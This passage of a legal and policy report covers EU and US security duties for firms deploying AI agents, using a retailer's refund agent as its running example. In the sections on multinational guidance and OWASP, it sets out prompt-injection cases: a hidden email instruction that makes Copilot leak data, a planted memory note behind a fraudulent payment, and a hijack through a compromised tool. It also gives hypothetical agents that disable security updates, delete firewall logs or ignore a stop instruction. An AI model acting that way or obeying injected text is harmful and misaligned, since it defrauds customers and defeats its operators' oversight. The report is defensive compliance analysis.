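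NIS2 also makes the board responsible for security. Under Article 20, managers must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold managers liable for failures. According to Ropes & Gray's *The EU's NIS2 Directive is in force but can it be enforced*, managers at "essential" entities, broadly the larger ones in the most critical sectors, also risk a temporary ban if their organisation misses an authority's deadlines. Online marketplaces are "important" entities, which face less strict rules, so the retailer's managers would not face that ban.

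Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 details the NIS2 Directive's general security measures for cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces and several other digital businesses. Its access rules cover systems as well as people, and include least privilege, separation of duties and unique identities. A refund agent fits these rules well if it has its own account and narrow permissions, but not if it uses a manager's login. The regulation may also bind the company that hosts the agent, if that company counts as a cloud or managed service provider.

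A directive binds private companies only through national law, and many countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline to transpose NIS2. The European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) announced infringement procedures the following month, and Goodwin's *Navigating NIS2* (2025) reports that 19 countries received a further formal warning in May 2025. Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026) counted five countries without a law in March 2026: France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. Luxembourg's law took effect on 10 May, after which Cullen International put the number at four.

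Ireland was one of the four, which matters to the retailer's Dublin subsidiary. The Irish parliament already had a bill, so a company there should check whether it has since become law, but would be unwise to wait for that before securing its agents. The Implementing Regulation applies directly, but it details duties that come from the directive, so it is debatable how far it binds companies in a country without a NIS2 law.

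National NIS2 laws also differ. Deloitte's *Navigating NIS2 Compliance* (2026) notes that Croatia, the Czech Republic and Poland have added sectors, while Belgium has kept the directive's sectors but written its own framework of security controls. A company may therefore be covered in one country but not in another.

### DORA and financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, covers banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and crypto-asset service providers, among others. For these firms, it replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and incident reporting. The retailer would come under DORA only through something like a licensed payments subsidiary.

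DORA requires financial firms to manage the risks of all their information and communication technology (ICT), with stricter rules for systems that support critical or important functions. It therefore covers more than the credit and trading agents that Mishcon de Reya associates with it.

A bank that uses an agent to settle disputes about card payments must record the agent and the systems it depends on, protect them, detect unusual behaviour and plan for recovery. The bank must also limit access to what approved functions require, which is the principle of least privilege, though the rule doesn't use that term. This limit addresses the weakness that mattered at Binance, where an internal AI tool had broad access. The bank's management bears final responsibility.

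DORA requires the bank to test the systems behind the dispute agent at least once a year if the agent supports a critical or important function. Institutions that the authorities select must also carry out threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. DORA doesn't mention prompt injection, but a test that left it out would be hard to defend, because prompt injection is the agent's most obvious weakness.

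The contract rules are probably the most demanding part for a bank that buys AI. Any contract for ICT services must state where the supplier will process data, how it will protect it, how it will help in an incident, and when the bank can terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, inspection and audit rights, the supplier's cooperation in penetration tests, and a transition period if the bank leaves.

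Some of these terms are hard to apply to AI suppliers. A software company that accepted a model maker's standard terms may agree to an audit of its own offices but have no power to let the bank inspect the model maker. Notice of changes is also difficult, because a model maker may update its model without treating the update as important, and the bank's agent may then settle disputes differently. A bank could ask for a fixed model version and time to test the next one. It also has to consider how easily it could replace the supplier, especially if all its agents run on the same model.

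### When a firm that ships an agent becomes a manufacturer

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to products with digital elements, including software that connects to a device or network. Its duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors, so a company that only uses an agent has no duties under the Act.

A manufacturer is a company that develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. This leads to different results for the retailer's own software:

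- If it builds a refund agent for internal use, it supplies no product, so the Act does not apply to the agent.
- If it publishes a shopping app with an agent inside, it becomes the manufacturer of the app. The part of the agent that runs on the retailer's servers also counts if the retailer is responsible for its design and the app needs it to perform one of its functions.

Mishcon de Reya expects most AI agents to fall within the Act. That may be too broad, since companies sell many agents purely as online services, and the Act covers remote processing only when it is part of a product.

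The Act can also matter when a firm uses an agent as a tool. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that may apply if a coding agent's code ends up in a digital product. The retailer would be responsible for a flaw in its app whether an employee or an agent wrote the faulty code.

A manufacturer must assess the product's risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings, protect it against unauthorised access and provide security updates, generally for at least five years. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

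If a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act is also a high-risk AI system, meeting that Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still need separate work, although Mishcon de Reya describes meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as compliance with the whole article. Companies that buy agents as products benefit indirectly from the Cyber Resilience Act, because from December 2027 they can ask a seller for its declaration of conformity and the date when security updates will end.

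### Pending reforms

The Commission proposed an omnibus on data and cyber rules in November 2025, separately from the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is not yet law, but national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes. The package would also change how companies report cyber and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

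The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which does not appear to have voted on its own position. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments proposed there to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy.

The Commission's original proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the same decision. This may be the proposal's most important change for agents. The proposal did not change Article 32, so a retailer has no reason to wait for the negotiations to end before securing its agents.

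In January 2026 the Commission also proposed a new Cybersecurity Act and targeted amendments to NIS2. The proposed Act would expand EU security certification and allow restrictions on high-risk technology suppliers from outside the EU. The amendments would simplify NIS2 and reduce the burden on smaller companies. Neither appears to have become law. A certificate that helped prove NIS2 compliance would be useful to suppliers of agents, but buyers cannot rely on one yet.

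### Where the laws overlap, and the conflict over logs

One control can often help a firm comply with several laws. For example, giving an agent its own account and narrow permissions helps an online marketplace comply with both the GDPR and NIS2. But the GDPR protects people, while NIS2 and DORA mainly protect services. If the refund agent sends a customer's address to a violent former partner, the harm may be grave under the GDPR and trivial under NIS2. A two-day outage that leaks no data may be grave under NIS2 and trivial under the GDPR. The AEPD accepts that an organisation can analyse such risks separately, but expects it to coordinate its measures against them.

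Security duties and data protection law conflict most over logs. Security teams want complete logs that go back a long way, because an intruder may go unnoticed for months. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires covered businesses to keep logs for a period they set in advance. But the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary and forbids keeping it for longer than its purpose requires.

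A full log of the refund agent would hold every email it read, or about 180,000 messages over six months at 1,000 requests a day. Some would include details nobody asked for, such as a foot operation that a customer mentions to explain why they returned a pair of shoes. The logs would also show how individual employees use the agent, and the AEPD warns that such logs can become profiles of staff. People may ask to see what the logs hold about them.

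The legal texts resolve part of this. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company required by statute to keep logs can use that obligation as its legal basis for processing the data. Otherwise, it can often rely on its legitimate interest in security, which the AEPD accepts where the processing is necessary and proportionate. The GDPR's security duty is also a reason to keep logs, since a company without them would struggle to detect a leak or prove that its security measures worked.

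A legal basis for logging does not determine how much to log or how long to keep the logs. The AEPD advises companies to record only what is needed for traceability and security, pseudonymise it and set an expiry date for each category of data. It also suggests that shared components, such as the language model, should not store the content of requests. That content would instead be kept in one log for each activity, where the company can control access and deletion.

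The retailer could, for example, keep the full text of each run for 30 days. For another eleven months, it could keep only the tool calls, amounts, times and model version, with a code in place of the customer's name. If an alert flagged a case, the retailer would keep the whole record until it finished investigating. No law prescribes these periods, and the coded records remain personal data as long as the retailer can link them to customers.

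Short retention can erase the best evidence of a prompt injection, which is the injected text. If an email planted a false note in the agent's memory, the 30-day log may no longer contain that email when the note is discovered. The retailer could keep the source text of each memory entry for as long as the entry exists, and delete the two together.

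## What security measures count as appropriate?

The GDPR, NIS2 and Article 15 of the AI Act all require "appropriate" measures, and other laws use "reasonable" similarly. Legislators prefer such words because a detailed list would go out of date quickly and would hold a village shop to the same standard as a bank. But a retailer then cannot look up whether its AI refund agent needs a payment limit, and has to predict what a regulator or judge would decide after something had gone wrong.

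### How regulators and courts interpret the word

A regulator usually asks what could have gone wrong, how likely it was and whom it would have hurt. It then looks at what the firm knew or should have known, which protections were available at the time and what they would have cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance each year that a hijacked refund agent leaks the addresses of 100,000 customers. Keeping email text away from the component that can search the order database costs €20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. On average this protects 4,000 people a year at €5 each, and a retailer with €4 billion in turnover could hardly call that disproportionate. Having staff read all 1,000 daily emails before the agent does, at three minutes each and €25 an hour, would cost about €456,000 a year. If that halved the remaining chance, it would protect another 500 people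 a year at more than €900 each. Regulators don't calculate this precisely, but they would probably expect the first measure and not the second.

Some laws require firms to consider voluntary standards. Under Article 21 of NIS2, organisations must consider the state of the art, the cost and, where applicable, relevant European and international standards. Even when a law does not mention standards, published advice is evidence that a risk was known and a remedy existed.

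A US federal appeals court relied on this kind of evidence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Wyndham over its weak security. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. The court disagreed, partly because the FTC had published a non-binding guidebook for businesses in 2007 that advised against many of the practices in its complaint. The court also held that the legal test weighs the likelihood and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and that Wyndham should have realised after the second break-in that it might fail this test.

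The court decided only that the FTC's case could go ahead, and Wyndham later settled. The guidebook therefore counted as a warning, not a rule that Wyndham had broken. The judgment doesn't bind European courts, but the Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in the Bulgarian tax agency case. It told national judges to examine the content of security measures and how the organisation carried them out, in light of the specific risks. A written policy would therefore do little to show that security was appropriate if staff ignored it.

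Copying competitors is a weak defence too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another US appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Five categories of risk in the multinational guidance

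*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) contains some of the broadest official advice on agents. The Directorate wrote it with five other agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), which announced it on 1 May. The agencies describe it as general material and not legal advice, but a regulator could cite it after an incident, much as the court cited the FTC's guidebook.

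The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering simpler solutions. For example, the retailer could refund unworn items through an ordinary web form with fixed rules, and keep the agent for claims that need some interpretation.

Read literally, this advice would rule out the recruitment agent and perhaps the refund agent, which handles addresses and money. But the agencies also recommend human approval for "high stakes" actions, which would be pointless if agents were never allowed to take them. A more workable reading is that anything an agent does unsupervised should be low-risk. A retailer that relies on this reading should record why it considers an €89 refund low-risk.

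The agencies divide the risks into five categories but arrange the controls by stage of a system's life, so many controls address several risks.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts, and nobody has reviewed its permissions since launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account took every action. The main controls are a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a fresh check before every privileged action. The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own permissions.

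Design and configuration risks come largely from decisions people make before launch. In one scenario close to the retailer's own situation, a support agent sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can exploit the outdated approval, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, separation between agents, and default settings that make an agent stop and ask when it is uncertain. They also advise a gradual rollout, in which the agent gains autonomy only as its results justify it.

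An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions, which the agencies call behaviour risk. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An insider might ask an agent to install a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs", leading the agent to delete the evidence. Behaviour risk also includes prompt injection. Controls include testing with hostile inputs, limits that the agent cannot override, human approval before high-impact actions, and a hold on any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

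Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. A small fault in how agents hand over tasks can make them replan repeatedly until the system is overloaded, and one agent may treat another's invented output as fact. Isolation, rate limits, authenticated messages between agents and checks on what tools return help contain such failures. These measures matter more for three recruitment agents that work in sequence than for a single refund agent.

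Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish why something happened. If several agents contribute to one payment, investigators may not be able to tell which one caused a mistake. The agencies recommend assigning clear responsibility for errors and keeping unified logs of the agents' actions where the agents cannot alter them. They concede that such logs can become very long and repetitive, so recording more does not necessarily improve oversight.

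Much of the advice on design and development is for companies that build agents. A deployer can use that advice to decide what to ask its suppliers, and can follow the advice on deployment and operation directly.

### How the other documents compare

The European standards body ETSI sets minimum requirements for "system operators", among others, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI notes that system operators can be deployers under the AI Act. Operators must limit a system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, test it before deployment, re-run evaluations on the models they intend to use, and log system and user actions. ETSI recommends but does not require that they analyse the logs and use independent security testers.

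ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It is voluntary and is not a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. It doesn't mention agents, and refers to indirect prompt injection only in its introduction.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security specialists, starts from known attacks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of ten risks on 9 December 2025 and linked six of them to named incidents or exploits. The first risk is goal hijacking, in which hidden text redirects an agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant Copilot send out data using the victim's own permissions.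 If a retailer's agent followed a similar email in November 2026, the retailer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. A refund agent may need permission to make payments, but it doesn't need to decide for itself which customers deserve a refund.

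ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including responsibilities, risk assessment, the effects of AI on people, internal audits and reviews by senior management. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate is evidence that the retailer has a process for managing AI risks, but it doesn't show that the refund agent resists hidden instructions.

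The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) so far offers less to deployers of agents. It plans "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents, but the project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated in October 2026, has only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The title follows a government order to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

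NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as "potential". Any guidelines from the wider programme, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), will be voluntary.

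The table compares the three documents with the most specific security measures. The OWASP column draws on Sotiropoulos's slides and on *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a list of controls that the software company LatticeFlow derived from OWASP's risks.

| Measure | Multinational guidance | ETSI standard | OWASP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Recommended | Not covered | Recommended |
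| Minimal permissions | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | General oversight recommended | Before high-impact actions |
| Protection from untrusted text | Filters and separate roles | General input checks | Checks on all text, including emails |
| Action logs | Recommended | Required | Recommended, in unalterable form |
| Way to stop the agent | Recommended | Not covered | Recommended for compromised parts |
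| Testing | Continuous | Before deployment | Regular simulated attacks |

"Required" here means that an organisation must take the measure if it wants to claim that it follows the standard.

The documents agree on permissions, logs and testing, but much of this advice comes from the same group of specialists, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI standard to earlier guidance from UK and US agencies and to a British government code. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, also wrote the guide to implementing that code. A NIST researcher sat on OWASP's review board, and the multinational guidance refers readers to both OWASP and ETSI. A regulator may still reasonably treat the shared advice as established good practice.

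ETSI and the multinational agencies differ mainly in how they treat cost. ETSI lets operators consider it when choosing controls, whereas the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Neither sets a maximum payment, a pass mark for tests or a retention period for logs, so the retailer has to choose and justify its own figures.

### A specification for the refund agent

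The retailer could turn this advice into eight requirements. The principles come from the documents, but the figures are illustrative.

1. The agent has its own account, which no employee or other agent uses, and its credentials expire after each case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both measures. They make it possible to tell the agent's actions from an employee's, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless.

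2. The agent can read only the order in question and request a refund to the original payment method. It cannot edit orders, delivery dates or its own permissions. This meets ETSI's requirement to grant only the permissions a system needs. The payment software checks every request afresh, as the multinational guidance recommends.

3. An employee approves any refund above €200. Under the multinational guidance, the people who design or operate the system decide when approval is necessary, never the agent. A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total, since 500 false refunds of €199 would cost €99,500. The software therefore also pauses all payments when the daily total reaches one and a half times its usual level. LatticeFlow lists such quotas and automatic cut-offs among its controls.

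4. The component that reads emails has no access to payments or the order database. It passes on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. LatticeFlow's list treats every email as untrusted, and the multinational guidance suggests separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles with clear boundaries.

5. The system logs every tool call, its result, the model version, the current instructions and the name of any employee who approved the payment. ETSI requires logs of system and user actions. The agent cannot write to the log store, so a hijacked agent cannot erase its tracks.

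6. Any shift supervisor can stop the agent. In guidance from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes ways to interrupt or halt agents among its suggested controls. The switch cancels the agent's credentials in the payment software, because a hijacked model might ignore an instruction to stop. Waiting claims go to staff, and the retailer tests the switch every three months.

7. No new model version handles real claims until it has passed the retailer's tests, and the old version stays available in case the new one fails. ETSI requires operators to re-run evaluations, and the multinational guidance recommends a way to return to a known good version. The tests include ordinary claims, each run several times, and 300 hostile emails. If none of the 300 succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would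 pass only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A new kind of attack could still work.

8. A named manager reviews permissions, limits, overrides and incidents every three months and reports to senior management once a year. ISO/IEC 42001 requires regular internal audits and management reviews, though it lets the organisation set the intervals. An independent tester also attacks the agent once a year, as ETSI recommends.

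Together, the second and fourth requirements should block a hidden instruction to send €500 to another account. A fraudster could still get an undeserved €89 for their own jacket, as they could by lying to an employee.

The specification would not stop an intruder who took over a supervisor's laptop and approved large refunds. Preventing that requires ordinary IT security, and the multinational agencies advise organisations to manage AI security as part of it. The retailer also needs its supplier's cooperation to meet the seventh requirement. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers give operators early access to new versions, so the retailer should secure that access in its contract.

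No single law requires all eight measures. Together they would give the retailer good evidence that its security is appropriate under the GDPR, if it keeps the test results and records its reasons for departing from any official advice. The €200 limit is one such departure because it does not satisfy the Spanish authority's Rule of 2.

### Cost, evidence and routine approval

Such lists can be expensive to follow. The multinational guidance alone contains more than 100 recommended practices. Some would be excessive for a shop, such as requiring cryptographic proof that agents are running unmodified code. Neither the agencies nor ETSI estimates what their controls would cost.

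But the law requires only those measures that are appropriate. Most of the measures in the retailer's specification are settings in software it already has or could reasonably ask its supplier to provide. If 40 refunds a day exceed €200 and an employee takes three minutes to check each one, approval costs about €18,000 a year at €25 an hour. A small shop with ten refunds a day could have an employee approve all of them in half an hour, and would then need fewer of the other controls.

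The controls are also largely unproven, so a firm could follow the advice carefully and still be hacked. The agencies admit that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which they say makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

This objection is strong for controls that depend on a model's behaviour, such as filters, trust scores and a second agent that checks the first. It is much weaker for permissions, payment limits and off switches, which the retailer can test by trying to break them. The retailer should also check what a supplier's security test measures. One of LatticeFlow's tests checks only whether an agent's instructions include a rule to treat incoming text as untrusted, so an agent can pass it and still follow a hidden instruction.

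People can also start approving an agent's actions routinely, without checking them. OWASP includes excessive trust in agents among its ten risks. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants a false note in an assistant's memory, and the assistant then reports that a supplier payment meets company policy. A finance employee trusts the report and approves the fraudulent payment.

Besides a small caseload and the original records, reviewers need a warning that does not come from the agent. LatticeFlow's list recommends plain-language risk summaries that the model has not written. For the refund agent, the payment software could display "third refund to this customer in 30 days" beside the claim.

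The retailer can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. It could plant two false claims a week among the real ones, or 26 in three months, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they approve ten of the 26, approval is not working as a safeguard, and the retailer should give them fewer cases or better information. The payment software must recognise the planted claims and withhold the money if a reviewer approves one.

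## What does United States law require?

As of December 2026, no federal statute sets general security duties for organisations that deploy AI. The retailer's parent company in Chicago therefore faces no equivalent of Article 15 or Article 26 of the EU AI Act in its American business. Its duties come from a 1914 consumer protection statute, rules for particular industries and state laws. Most of these laws and rules apply to computer systems in general, so they cover an agent because of the data it can access or the decisions it makes.

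### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC enforces it against most companies, though not against banks.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. An advertisement claiming that nobody could hack the retailer's refund agent would be deceptive, because no current model resists every attack. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Small harms to many people can add up to substantial injury. If the agent leaked 100,000 customers' account details and each spent half an hour securing their account, they would lose 50,000 hours in total. Like the GDPR, Section 5 probably would not cover a loss of only the retailer's own money, because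 no consumer would be injured.

The FTC's 2025 order against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, shows what the agency expects on data security. Attackers broke into GoDaddy's systems several times between 2019 and 2022. The FTC alleged that the company had not kept an inventory of its systems, managed software updates, properly logged security events or separated its shared hosting from less secure parts of its network. The order, which settled the case, forbids GoDaddy to misrepresent its security and requires a comprehensive security programme that an independent assessor reviews at the start and then every two years. A firm that does not know which AI agents it runs, or keeps no record of what they do, has some of the same weaknesses.

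The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved a situation closer to the retailer's, because Rite Aid had bought its AI from outside vendors. Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its error rate afterwards, and had given it poor-quality photographs.

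The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any models built from them. If Rite Aid later uses another automated biometric system, the company must test and monitor the system and shut it down if the company cannot control the risks to consumers. These duties resemble those in Article 26 of the AI Act, but the order binds only Rite Aid. Other companies can use it as evidence of what the FTC considers unfair.

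The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It must first obtain an order, and the company can then be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down one such order because it told a medical laboratory to make its security reasonable without specifying how. The FTC has since written more detailed orders, which also give other firms a clearer idea of what it expects.

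The FTC's recent work on AI has mostly concerned issues other than security. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, under the administration's policy of lighter AI regulation. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly distort their systems' outputs for ideological ends. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that, under the proposal, ordinary AI mistakes would not in themselves violate Section 5, but overstating a system's accuracy could still be deceptive. A retailer that publishes an accuracy figure for its agent should therefore keep the test results that support it.

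### Finance and health

The FTC's Safeguards Rule is much more specific than Section 5. It covers financial firms that banking regulators don't oversee, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and tax preparers. It also covers retailers that issue their own credit cards directly to consumers, so the Chicago company could come under the rule if it launched a store card.

The rule requires a firm to put a qualified person in charge of security and assess its risks in writing. The firm must also:

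- limit access to the customer information each user needs;
- encrypt that information and require multi-factor authentication;
- log users' activity and watch for unauthorised access;
- monitor its systems continuously, or run a penetration test every year and a vulnerability scan every six months;
- choose suppliers that can protect the data, bind them by contract and reassess them periodically.

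The rule exempts firms with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some of these duties.

The rule does not mention AI, but the firm must control the risks it identifies in its assessment, and an agent that can read every cardholder's file is an obvious risk. The firm would still have this duty if it argued that software falls outside the rule's access limits, which are written for "authorized users", a term that covers people.

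New York's Department of Financial Services has its own cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses, which requires many of the same controls and adds personal accountability. Each April, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign a statement that the firm complied during the previous year, or admit where it did not. If a bank gave an agent unrestricted access to customer accounts, its executives would have to consider that access before signing.

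In October 2024 the department published guidance on how the existing regulation applies to AI, which adds no new requirements. It advises firms to include their own and their suppliers' AI in their risk assessments. It also advises firms that use AI products to consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private data. Most of the guidance concerns criminals who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice, and little of it covers agents that act for the firm.

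The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. They must analyse risks to electronic patient data, control access to it, verify the identity of anyone seeking access and record activity in their systems. A hospital that lets a software company's agent read patient records also needs a contract in which the company promises to protect them. Some of the rule's measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation may document why a measure is unreasonable for it and use an alternative. The federal health department proposed in January 2025 to remove most of this flexibility, so organisations should check the proposal's status before relying on an alternative.

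Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data. If a customer emails the retailer's refund agent about a foot operation, HIPAA does not protect the email, because a clothes shop is neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer. If the retailer opened a pharmacy and used the same agent for prescription refunds, it would have to meet HIPAA's Security Rule for those messages.

### State security and AI laws

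Many states require any business that holds certain personal information to protect it with reasonable security, whether or not the business uses AI. Illinois, where the parent is based, has such a law, and so do California and New York. These laws are the nearest American equivalent to Article 32 of the GDPR but usually cover less personal data. The Illinois law, for example, protects a person's name in combination with details such as a social security number or a bank account number and its password. A refund agent that leaked only names and home addresses would probably not breach it.

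Laws aimed at AI or automated decisions add other duties. The table shows three of the most important.

| State law | Main duties for a deployer | Status in December 2026 | Effect of following a NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and human review for important decisions | Adopted; applies from 1 January 2027 | No legal defence |
| California, privacy regulations | Cybersecurity audits; notice and choice about automated decisions | In force; main automated-decision duties start 1 January 2027, first audit reports due 1 April 2028 | An audit against NIST's cybersecurity framework can count if it covers everything required |
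| Texas, HB 149 | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage violence, self-harm or crime | In force since 1 January 2026 | Limited defence |

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which never took effect. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems every year. In April 2026 xAI challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department moved to intervene, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Colorado replaced the law in May. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new version drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

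Colorado's new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It applies more broadly in finance and healthcare than the old one, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It also stops developers and deployers from shifting responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the deployer's duties. If the retailer uses its recruitment agent for jobs in Colorado, it must tell applicants beforehand, give rejected applicants information within 30 days and keep compliance records for at least three years. In some circumstances it must also let them correct their data and have a person review the decision.

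The law probably does not cover the refund agent, because it excludes customer service that does not materially influence a covered decision. Neither version of the law would have required the retailer to secure either agent against prompt injection.

Enforcement may start later than the duties. LawFuel reported in June that a court stay on enforcement also covers the new law. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI has 28 days after the state completes its rules to make that request. If Colorado completed the rules on 15 December, xAI could wait until 12 January to file. The stay doesn't change the law's start date, so a retailer that ignored the law in January might still face enforcement later.

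Colorado published an interim draft of the rules in October. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The objection is fair. The request for more time is weaker for duties that appear in the statute itself, such as telling applicants about the agent, because companies have known about those since May.

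California's privacy regulations contain the most substantial new security duty of the three. A business with revenue above about $26 million that handles the personal information of at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households must have an independent auditor examine its cybersecurity every year. The auditor may be an employee if the business protects their independence. The audit covers access controls, inventories, logs, testing, suppliers and incident response, where they apply.

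Large companies must complete their first audit report, which will cover all of 2027, by 1 April 2028. If the retailer has enough Californian customers, it needs a record of its refund agent's permissions and logs from January 2027. The regulations do not single out agents, but an agent that can search customers' orders is clearly part of the system under audit.

California's rules on automated decisions apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision such as hiring. From January 2027, a business must give notice before using such technology, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The recruitment agent falls outside these rules if a recruiter understands its output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's test is broader because it also covers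 an agent that materially influences a recruiter's decision. The retailer could therefore owe duties to an applicant in Denver that it does not owe to one in Los Angeles.

The Texas law mainly prohibits using AI for harmful purposes. It bans developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal outcome alone does not prove that intent. A retailer whose agent mistakenly ranked female job applicants lower would probably not breach the law, although federal employment law might still apply. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

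The Texas safe harbour gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. These include feedback, hostile testing and internal review, though internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Following the framework without looking for violations would not be enough. Colorado's 2024 law also rewarded companies that followed such frameworks, but the compliance company GLACIS (2026) notes that following them is no longer a legal defence there.

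None of the three state AI laws sets a general standard for defending agents against attack. Texas comes closest to examining such defenses, because its attorney general can demand information about a company's safeguards and how it monitors a system after deployment.

### The federal effort to override state laws

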